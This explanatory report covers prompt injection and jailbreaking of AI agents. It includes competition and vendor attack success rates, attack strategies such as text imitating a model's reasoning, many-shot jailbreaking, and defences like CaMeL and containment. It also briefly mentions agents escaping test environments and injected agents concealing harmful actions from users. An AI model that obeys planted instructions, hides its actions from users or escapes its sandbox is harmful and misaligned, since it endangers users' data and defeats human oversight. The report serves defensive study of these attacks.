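The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools such as a shop's order system, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Each scenario started partway through an ordinary task and gave the attacker one place to insert text, such as an email or a comment in a file. The harmful action was always close to the agent's real work. For example, an agent sorting email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user missed it.

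In most scenarios an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply hid this from the user. The second check matters because few people read the long log of an agent's actions. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, which made it harder to concentrate on a favourite target.

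Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. The number of successes against each model also rose fairly steadily throughout the contest, so participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks.

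The published rates count only attacks that stayed hidden, so they understate how often agents did harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those passed the concealment check, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, 23.7% of harmful actions passed the check, so its published rate of 0.5% suggests that it carried out the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

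A model's general ability did not reliably predict its resistance to hidden instructions. Scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with attack success, and the correlation could have been chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that how a developer trains its models matters more than general ability. This suggests retraining is worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee resistance. Meta trained SecAlign-70B specifically to resist injections, yet it was among the open-weight models, which were generally easier to attack than Claude or GPT-5.

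The most successful attacks are consistent with the idea that models can't reliably tell where text comes from. Planted text that imitated the model's own reasoning had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies the researchers identified. Claude and GPT models were also relatively vulnerable to text that imitated the markers separating parts of the input.

The researchers then tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Models from different developers therefore share some weaknesses, and a fix that one company develops may help the others.

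These conditions partly favoured the attackers, who could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would usually have to guess that action. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any filters around their models. But each attack had only one chance to influence the agent and could not adapt to its reply. The rates are useful for comparing models but don't measure how often attacks succeed in daily use.

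### Results for Claude

Anthropic publishes more injection results than its main competitors, which makes Claude the easiest model to follow over time. The numbers depend heavily on the test, however. Opus 4.5 has at least five published success rates:

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Public competition, all attempts | 0.5% |
| Attacks that had already beaten at least one model in the competition | 2.5% |
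| An earlier Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, one attempt | 4.7% |
| Anthropic's automated attacker in the Chrome browser, model alone | 8.0% |
| The same attacker, with improved safeguards | 1.4% |

The highest rate is 16 times the lowest. Competition attempts included many failed experiments, while the later tests used attacks or techniques that had already worked. The last two rows come from Anthropic. It also tested an older set of safeguards for its Chrome extension, which cut the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%.

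Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded more often in some tasks than in others. VentureBeat reports that in a coding test, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

By July, Anthropic was comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5. The rates below are for models using extended thinking, which means they reason at length before acting. Anthropic allowed 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and screen tests, and ten in the browser test.

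| Test | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 5 alone | Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% | 0.56% | 2.09% | 0.18% |
| Operating a screen | 7.14% | 0.54% | 5.11% | 0.25% |
| Web browser | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0.08% | 0% |

Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded between about an eighth and a thirteenth as often as attacks on its predecessor, Opus 4.8. These rates can't be compared directly with those for Opus 4.6 because Anthropic changed its tests between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.6 had a perfect coding score and Opus 4.8 did not, but Opus 4.8 also faced a different test.

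The improvement was uneven across Anthropic's other models. Attacks on Mythos 5, a more powerful model than Opus 5, succeeded in only 0.45% of attempts in the coding test but 29.7% in the browser. Sonnet 5, a smaller model, had the lowest rate of all in the browser without safeguards, at 0.93%. Extended thinking lowered Opus 4.8's rate in coding from 17.44% but raised its rate in the browser. Developers can't assume that a fix for one kind of task will work for another.

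### The browser result

The browser test attracted the most attention. Anthropic kept its 129 scenarios out of the model's training. Without added safeguards, the attacker succeeded at least once in 11 scenarios when Opus 5 used extended thinking and in 15 when it did not. Every attack failed when a protection called auto mode was switched on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called the result "a big deal".

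The zero is mostly due to auto mode, which checks both the incoming text and the actions the agent is about to take, so an attack has to get past both checks. Mythos 5 also scored zero with auto mode, compared with 29.7% without it. Opus 4.8's rate fell from 31.5% to 0.08%, or one successful attempt out of 1,290. Training made Opus 5 more resistant, but the test can't show how much that adds when auto mode is on, because almost no attacks succeeded against the other two models either.

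Zero successful attacks also don't prove that the true success rate is zero. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of all the situations an agent might meet, attacks with a true success rate of 2.3% would still fail in all 129 about one time in 20. An attacker who searched for a weak spot would succeed more often than random sampling suggests.

The published rates also don't cover Claude Cowork without auto mode, which is a common way to use the product. Anthropic ran the test in Cowork, which always checks incoming text, but published results only for no safeguards and for full auto mode. People who use Cowork without auto mode presumably face a rate between the two.

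In August 2026, a month after the results appeared, an attack got past auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), SnipVote's summary of a post by Willison, reports that the attack worked 80% of the time. The browser test covered a different product, so this doesn't contradict its score of zero, but it does show that a perfect score in one product can be a poor guide to how well another resists attacks.

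### Other developers and newer models

Gray Swan and its partners built a new benchmark from a later round of the competition. It has 28 new scenarios and uses attacks that had worked well across several models. Anthropic ran it on its own models and on competitors'. The table shows how likely an attacker was to succeed within 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
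| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

OpenAI's best result hardly changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and its other two GPT-5.6 models did worse, so the steep fall between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 was not typical of the whole industry. Anthropic had a stake in the outcome, since it proposed the original competition, helped to design the benchmark and published this comparison. Its test settings did not obviously favour Claude, though, because it tested its own models without extra safeguards and competitors' models through public services that may have included them.

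Google's models became more resistant to attacks between generations. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the successful attacks from the first competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model, because some of the attacks were selected for having beaten it. The newer benchmark is unfair to Gemini 3.1 Pro for the same reason, since it drew on attacks against that model.

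Meta has put much of its effort into software that runs alongside the model. VentureBeat reports that two of Meta's tools, a classifier and a program that audits the agent's behaviour, together cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public benchmark of 97 tasks. This result reflects the added tools and that particular benchmark, so it can't be compared directly with the results for Claude or GPT.

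Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant to injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's system card reports that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test reported, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. When users themselves made malicious requests of the agent, Opus 5.5 refused less often than any other model in the comparison. Resisting injected instructions and refusing a user's harmful requests are separate skills, so a developer can improve one while the other gets worse.

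Cheaper models need the same attention because businesses often choose them to read large amounts of text. Anthropic released its low-cost Haiku 5.5 in October 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that in coding and screen tests it largely matched the company's leading models against attackers who adapted to it. It was weaker than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mainly when operating a screen. Opus 5.5 can also delegate coding work to Haiku 5.5, so a system built around a strong model may leave some of the reading to a weaker one.

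### What the tests leave out

A fixed benchmark gets easier as developers learn what is in it. Anthropic stopped reporting one of Gray Swan's earlier benchmarks because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. To address this, Gray Swan plans to hold new competitions every quarter. It also gives each participating company the attacks that worked on its models. This helps the company fix those models but may make later attacks of the same kind look less dangerous than they are.

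Fixed sets of attacks also tend to favour new models. Organisers collect the attacks by testing them on whatever models exist at the time, and attacks that work on weak models seldom work on strong ones. A low score may mean that a model has few weaknesses, or that nobody has yet spent enough time looking for them.

Tests with attackers who can adapt give a better idea of the remaining risk. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero, but attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. OpenAI and Anthropic built their automated attackers partly in response to this kind of weakness in testing.

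An adaptive test can be less demanding than it sounds. In the coding test of Opus 5, the automated attacker had practised on the same scenarios but against older models, so it had not learned the weaknesses of Opus 5. For earlier releases, Anthropic had also offered outsiders rewards for attacking its latest model. It was still setting up that programme for Opus 5 when it published the system card, so customers got the model before those results were available.

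Attack success rates also don't measure usefulness. An agent that ignored every instruction in every document would score perfectly on all these tests, but it couldn't follow installation steps its user had pointed it to. Wallace and colleagues found some loss of usefulness of this kind in 2024. To judge newer repairs properly, we would need to measure how often each model ignores legitimate instructions in the same settings as the attacks.

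### Whether the problem can be solved

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. The same month, the NCSC also doubted that anyone would find a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and advised organisations to limit the damage a successful attack could do.

The falling rates are consistent with the NCSC's argument that a model which reads instructions and data together can't be guaranteed to keep them apart. Opus 5 reads them together just as GPT-3 did, and it still follows planted instructions some of the time when it works alone. Training has made the mistake less common but not impossible. Schneier takes much the same view.

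Whether a low rate is good enough depends on how many agents read the attacker's text and what those agents can do. On the newer Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If 10,000 agents running Opus 5 each read one planted text of similar quality, about 20 would follow it on average. With GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a rate of 3.1%, about 310 would. The lower rate would protect many more people, but 20 stolen inboxes might still make the attack worthwhile.

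OpenAI's comparison with scams is reasonable up to a point. Banks and email providers have never eliminated fraud, but they keep losses low enough that people still use them. However, a scammer has to persuade people with different habits and suspicions, while thousands of agents may run the same model and have the same weaknesses. Wording that works on one agent may work on many others until the developer notices and retrains the model.

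For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues argue that training models to resist prompt injections is not enough. They recommend designing agents so that untrusted text can't control an agent's next action, and giving each agent only the permissions it needs.

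## Limiting what an agent can do before it is released

Training has made agents harder to fool, but even the best sometimes follow planted instructions. Developers can design an agent to limit the harm it can do when its model is fooled. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for this approach. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to distinguish instructions from data, and calls for a deterministic mechanism, one that applies fixed rules, to decide when an agent may follow new instructions.

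Limits on what an agent can do are easier to add before launch. After ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI found that restricting its images with a simple browser rule would have broken plugins that had come to depend on them.

### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one such design, CaMeL, in 2025. It builds on the "dual LLM" pattern that Simon Willison proposed in April 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools but never sees outside text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, without seeing what they contain.

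*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives an example of a weakness that the DeepMind researchers found in this pattern. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

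CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a way of tracking data:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program, in a restricted version of the Python language, that sets out which tools to use and in what order.
2. When the program needs a fact from outside text, it hands the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value in a fixed format, such as an email address.
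3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and a value worked out from other values inherits their labels.
4. Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), each policy is a Python function that inspects the tool and its inputs, then allows or denies the action and gives a reason.

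The DeepMind paper calls the labels "capabilities", an old term in computer security that has nothing to do with what a model can do.

In Willison's example, a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder there.

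Suppose an attacker wrote the email and hid two instructions in it. The first, to forward the whole inbox, fails because the program has no step for forwarding anything and the quarantined model has no tools. The second is to give the attacker's address as Bob's, and the quarantined model may well do so. But the interpreter has labelled the email as untrusted, and the address inherits that label. The policy allows messages only to trusted recipients, so the system can stop and ask the user to approve the address. If the address is already trusted under the policy, the system sends the reminder without asking.

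Using separate models for reading and planning may also help privacy. Extracting an address from an email is easier than planning, so a small model on the user's own computer could read the emails. The company that hosts the planning model would then never see them.

### Test results and costs

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 harmless tasks and 35 attacker goals in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel software. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues adapted it in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) so that several agents shared each task. They ran 949 attacked tasks for each model, first without CaMeL and then with CaMeL on every agent.

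| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

CaMeL keeps outside text away from an agent's planner, however an attacker words it. This made GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro much more resistant to attacks on one benchmark, but GPT-5.5 already did so well without CaMeL that it had no room to improve. The benchmark was too easy to reveal GPT-5.5's weaknesses, since the model did much worse on Gray Swan's newer one.

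The main drawback is that agents finish fewer tasks. On a separate benchmark of multi-step professional work, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, lost 13.4 points on average. The planner has to write its whole program before any tool returns results, so it can't adjust to them. The researchers also had to add descriptions of each tool's output format, which the planner would otherwise have had to guess.

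In other tests, CaMeL completed few tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) tested it with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and reports no successful attacks and about 30% of harmless tasks completed. Both papers propose rival defences, so their researchers had little reason to tune CaMeL to perform well. SecureClaw's own system completed 59 of the harmless tasks, with a low rate of successful attacks, though higher than CaMeL's.

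A policy caught the false address in the email example, but policies also reduce CaMeL's usefulness further. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, so their results probably understate how much full protection reduces usefulness.

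CaMeL also takes more computing. On GPT-4o, the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). *CapLite* (2026) measured a similar increase on small models, from 28,000 tokens per task with no defence to 93,700 with CaMeL, and 20 of 13,935 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. The CapLite system used 17,100 tokens per task, fewer than an undefended agent, and let no attacks through while completing about as many tasks as CaMeL. Strong protection therefore doesn't have to take more computing, at least on small models, but neither system was very useful there.

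### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL provides what security researchers call control-flow integrity. The agent can use only the tools listed in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information, and only in the plan's order. Outside text can affect which of the plan's branches the agent takes, but it can't add new ones.

CaMeL's policies can restrict where information goes, but they can't verify that it is correct. An attacker's email can still lead the quarantined model to write a false summary or put misleading text into a message the user asked for. CaMeL also treats the user's entire request as trusted, so it gives no protection if the user pastes in malicious text.

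CaMeL can't handle tasks in which outside text specifies the steps, as Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. CaMeL's planner never reads that text, so it can't follow an installation guide, even one the user has chosen.

#### Several agents working together

The protection can fail when one agent passes work to another, even if CaMeL guards both. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents: a coordinator, one that read a database and one that sent messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service. The database also contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

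The database agent and the coordinator treated that text as untrusted data and kept to their plans. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated everything in the request as instructions from its user, so its planner read the planted text and added the email. Every attack that got past CaMeL in the benchmark worked this way.

The researchers also proved that the problem is general. If a system has two or more agents in a hierarchy, at least one of their tools returns untrusted text, and agents can use one tool's result in their next request, then some user request will carry the untrusted text into an agent's instructions.

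A repair called multi-CaMeL gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and its interpreter blocks any tool's output from entering the instructions. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against it. On the professional tasks, it lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

#### Agents that operate a screen

An agent that uses a mouse and keyboard normally looks at the screen before every action, but CaMeL does not let its planner do this. Foerster and colleagues instead had the planner write out in advance what to do in each situation the agent might meet, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks, and about half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used. The agents kept at most 57%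 of the performance of leading models working without the restriction, though some small open-source models improved.

Policies are also hard to write for this kind of work. A rule can limit who receives an email, but the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues showed that an advertisement made to look like a cookie notice could send the agent to an attacker's site. The agent was still following its plan, which included dealing with cookie notices. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and consulting a second model, but found ways to defeat both checks.

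#### Policies and tracking

Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. CaMeLoT notes that each CaMeL policy applies to a single action, so rules about a sequence of actions are harder to express. Strict policies produce more approval requests, which tired users may accept without reading. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to think about security policies.

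Garby and colleagues found gaps in the tracking itself. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a secret causes the program to change it, but not when a secret causes the program to leave it unchanged, even though the unchanged value reveals just as much. CaMeL also doesn't track the code that restarts the program after a failure, so an attacker who can trigger enough restarts could extract a secret one bit at a time. A planner working from an honest request is unlikely to write a program with the first flaw, so that gap probably matters more to the guarantee than to everyday use.

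CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound, and the DeepMind researchers called formal work on it a "crucial direction". Garby and colleagues built an alternative and used the proof checker Lean to prove its main security properties. Their system was about as useful on the banking tasks as CaMeL without policy checks, but attacks still succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

### Simpler designs

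Many products don't need an agent that can attempt anything. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that a more limited agent can be both useful and much safer. The guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six ways to do this, each of which rules out some tasks or leaves some risk.

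| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests that the developer didn't foresee |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Changing course in response to what it finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't divide into small, independent judgements |
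| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text | A planner that can look at the material |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Steps that nobody could specify in advance |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's words before the model writes its reply | Details of the request that the reply might need |

Map-reduce suits a task such as finding this month's invoices and emailing them to the accounts department. An ordinary agent might open a malicious file and follow an instruction in it to send other documents to an attacker. With map-reduce, the model that reads each file can answer only whether that file is an invoice. A malicious instruction can still cause its own file to be included, but it can't affect how the agent treats the others.

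Context minimisation guards against a dishonest user. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a price and add instructions to offer a large discount. The system turns the question into a database search, deletes the customer's message and writes the reply from the search results alone.

A fixed plan is only as safe as the actions in it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that may only search for files and move them. Even with these seemingly harmless actions, planted text could make the assistant find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

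For an email assistant, they expect a fixed plan or a dual LLM to reduce usefulness only slightly, because the assistant's choice of actions should rarely depend on outside text. An attacker could still tamper with the contents of a reply, for instance by hiding private information in invisible characters. Asking the user to approve each message would catch many attacks, but the user might miss hidden information. Approval is also harder to give by voice than at a desktop computer.

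These assessments come from reasoning about ten example applications, and the paper doesn't measure how much each pattern reduces usefulness. In tests of CaMeL, even the strongest models completed fewer tasks when they had to plan everything in advance, so the claim that an email assistant would lose little may be too optimistic.

### ChatGPT Atlas at launch

OpenAI released its Atlas browser for Mac on 21 October 2025, with an agent for paying customers. Unlike CaMeL, Atlas didn't separate planning from reading, so the agent that read a web page also decided what to click next. OpenAI limited the possible damage in other ways, listed in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025).

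- The agent could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions.
- It could not open other apps or reach the computer's files.
- On certain sensitive sites, such as those of banks, it paused to make sure the user was watching.
- Users could run it in logged-out mode, in which it had no access to their online accounts unless they specifically approved it.

ChatGPT might also ask for permission before opening tabs and clicking. The demonstration showed a button to stop the agent and another to take control from it (Axios, *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas*, 2025).

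OpenAI spent thousands of hours attacking the agent before launch and warned users that "our safeguards will not stop every attack". Within a day of the launch, researchers showed that planted instructions could still influence it. This was unsurprising, because the controls on the list only limit what a model can do once it has been fooled.

The bans on code, downloads and other apps gave the strongest protection, because they didn't depend on the agent's judgement or the user's attention. For example, a planted instruction could not make the agent install an extension. But the bans didn't cover the ordinary website actions the agent was built to perform, such as sending a message or placing an order.

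Logged-out mode protected the user's accounts, but people had to choose it and accept a much less useful agent. Ordering groceries for a dinner party, one of OpenAI's examples, usually requires an account with a shop. In its own testing, OpenAI later found an attack in which the agent emailed a resignation, which also required access to the user's inbox.

Watch mode and the stop button relied on a person noticing the problem in time. OpenAI required users to watch the agent only on selected sites, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at launch, "You can watch it or you don't have to." Willison wrote that the main defence seemed to be expecting the user to watch the agent carefully at all times. A user who did this would lose much of the benefit of handing over the task and might still miss an instruction hidden in the page.

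The controls therefore reduced the harm a successful injection could do, but left logged-in accounts exposed whenever the user wasn't paying attention. OpenAI had also designed its safeguards so that it could adapt them quickly to new attacks, and by December it had released a retrained agent to users. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reports that OpenAI then set 9 August 2026 as the closing date for Atlas and moved its browsing agent into the ChatGPT desktop app. Stan describes the closure as part of a wider cut in side projects, not a response to security problems.

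### Containment as agents gain access

As an agent becomes more useful, its developers have more reason to loosen its limits. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) splits the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents become more capable and companies give them more access. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. By May 2026, it routinely granted that access because its developers got more done that way.

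Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened containment after agents got out of test environments and reached other computer systems. These incidents happened during tests, not in products the public was using. According to *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026), Anthropic added real-time monitoring, stronger sandboxes (closed-off environments for running software) and stricter controls on training.

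## Long prompts that override safety training

In April 2024, Anthropic disclosed that a long prompt with enough examples of an assistant behaving badly can override a model's safety training, a weakness it called many-shot jailbreaking. The attack had become practical because developers had greatly lengthened context windows over the previous year. Anthropic found that retraining the model only increased the number of examples the attack needed, and that changing the prompt before it reached the model worked better.

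### How longer windows created the weakness

At the start of 2023, a context window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). By April 2024, some models could process a million tokens or more, enough for several long novels.

Longer windows also left room for more examples. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations, a model will usually go on to translate the next word. Researchers call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so its effects don't last beyond the prompt. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) measured it on six ordinary sets of questions, on subjects such as trivia, logic and common sense, and found that the model kept improving as the number of examples grew. Larger models tended to improve more with each added example.

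Harmful examples had a similar effect. The table shows how often Claude 2.0, a 2023 Anthropic model, gave a harmful answer to four kinds of request.

| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

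Anil and colleagues found the same weakness in models other than Claude. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B on yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, and with enough examples in the prompt, every model gave the harmful answer almost every time.

Safety training worked well on prompts as short as those of early 2023. It stopped being enough when developers lengthened the context window, which Anil and colleagues call a "seemingly innocuous update". O'Brien and colleagues had warned about this kind of change to a product after launch.

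### Discovery and disclosure

Anthropic found the weakness in its own research, so it could prepare safeguards before telling the public.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| During 2023 | Developers release models with much longer context windows |
| By 28 January 2024 | Anthropic's research is probably under way |
| Before 2 April 2024 | Anthropic briefs other developers and academics in confidence, and adds its first safeguards |
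| 2 April 2024 | Anthropic publishes the research |

The January date comes from the paper's list of references, which records when the researchers consulted a page of OpenAI's documentation. They may have discovered the weakness well before that. Anthropic didn't give dates for the discovery, the briefing or the first safeguard, so we can't calculate the time to first mitigation. Anthropic's customers had some protection by the day of publication, but it is unclear when the other companies' customers got any.

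Anthropic argued for publishing the attack because it was simple and researchers had already studied shorter versions, so others would probably find it soon. It also judged that models at the time didn't yet pose catastrophic risks.

The basic attack required API access because consumer apps such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai didn't let users set up a prompt in the necessary form. Businesses and programmers using the API therefore had the greatest need for a safeguard. Anthropic said it had put mitigations on its "systems" but didn't name the products.

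### The power law

The number of examples affects the attack in a regular way, which Anil and colleagues describe with a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | *n* examples)] = *C* *n*^(−*a*) + *K*

- *n* is the number of examples of bad behaviour in the prompt.
- P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, and E is the average over many requests. The left side falls as harmful answers become more likely, and would reach zero if they were certain.
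- *C* sets how far the curve starts above its floor. With one example, the left side equals *C* + *K*.
- *a*, the exponent, sets how quickly the model learns from further examples.
- *K* is the floor that the curve approaches as the number of examples grows without limit. It has nothing to do with the number of attempts, which had the same letter in the earlier formula.

The researchers tracked this curve while training models in the usual ways, by having them imitate good answers and rewarding good behaviour. *C* rose, so harmful answers became less likely when the prompt contained few examples. But *a* did not fall, and *K* hardly moved. They then trained a model specifically to respond safely to attacks with up to ten examples, and tested it with up to 30. Again *C* rose and *a* stayed about the same. Training a smaller model by reward gave a similar result.

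A likely reason is that safety training and in-context learning affect different parts of the formula. Safety training makes the model less likely to give a harmful answer initially, which raises *C*. The exponent reflects how the model learns from examples of any kind, which safety training doesn't seem to change. The exponents were similar for all four kinds of harmful request, despite their different content.

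Anil and colleagues also analyzed a simplified mathematical model in which the network averages the information from all the examples. The variance of an average of *n* random examples shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, and this carries through to the network's answer, giving an exponent of 1 whatever the examples are about. They didn't test whether real models work this way. If harmful and harmless learning share a mechanism, a developer who weakens one may weaken the other.

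### Why retraining only delays the failure

Suppose an attack succeeds once the left side of the formula falls to some level *L*, which is above the floor *K*. Setting the right side equal to *L* and solving for *n* gives the number of examples the attacker needs:

*n* = (*C* / (*L* − *K*))^(1/*a*)

If training doubles *C*, the attacker needs 2^(1/*a*) times as many examples, whatever the values of *L* and *K*. When *a* = 1/2, that is four times as many.

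Suppose a yes-or-no question has *a* = 1/2 and *K* = 0, and the model has a 1% chance of giving the harmful answer after one example. Then *C* is −log(0.01), or about 4.6. The chance reaches 50% when the left side falls to 0.69, which takes (4.6 / 0.69)², or about 44 examples. Doubling *C* cuts the chance after one example from 1% to 0.01%. That would look like a hundredfold improvement in a test with short prompts, but about 177 examples would still bring the chance to 50%.

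Longer windows can cancel such a gain. A window that grows from 4,000 tokens to a million can hold 250 times as many examples. With *a* = 1/2, training would have to multiply *C* by about 16, the square root of 250, to offset that increase.

Retraining may still be enough for a product with a fixed context window, if the attack then needs more examples than the window can hold. Anil and colleagues doubt that this would last, because combining the attack with another jailbreak reduced the number of examples it needed. To protect a model at any prompt length, training would have to bring *a* close to zero or raise *K* above the level at which attacks succeed.

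Other kinds of training might manage this. In *best of n jailbreaking*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant noted that circuit breaking had changed the exponent "a bit". Circuit breaking trains a model to disrupt its own internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful. But that result came from a different attack, which uses many repeated attempts rather than one long prompt.

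### Why Anthropic kept the long window

Anthropic acknowledged that limiting the context window would be the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but rejected this because users would lose the benefits of longer inputs. Microsoft had accepted a similar loss, at least briefly, when it capped the length of Bing conversations.

The results for Claude 2.0 suggest that Anthropic would have needed a context window shorter than those of early 2023 to keep every success rate near 1%. The longest prompts in that test contained 205 examples and nearly 70,000 tokens, or roughly 340 tokens per example. Attacks with eight examples, or about 2,700 tokens, succeeded around 1% of the time or less. A 4,000-token window would have room for about 12 examples of that length, and by 16 examples the success rate for deceptive requests was 5.9%. Even with a shorter window, an attacker could have fitted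 in more examples by shortening them.

### Screening and changing the prompt

Anthropic had more success with methods that classify a prompt and modify it before it reaches the model. One of these cut an attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

The paper gives the same two figures for a defence that adds a warning before and after the user's prompt. The warning tells the model that the question may be a trick and that it is free to refuse. Anil and colleagues tested this defence on Claude 2.0 with 205 examples in each prompt. They also tried placing 20 examples of refusals before the prompt, which reduced the attack's success rate only to 54%.

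The paper's main text says that the test covered only deceptive requests, but an appendix says that it used 256 questions from every category. The appendix is probably right. Without a defence, the success rate averaged 59% over the four categories, close to the 61% in this test, but was 73% for deceptive requests alone.

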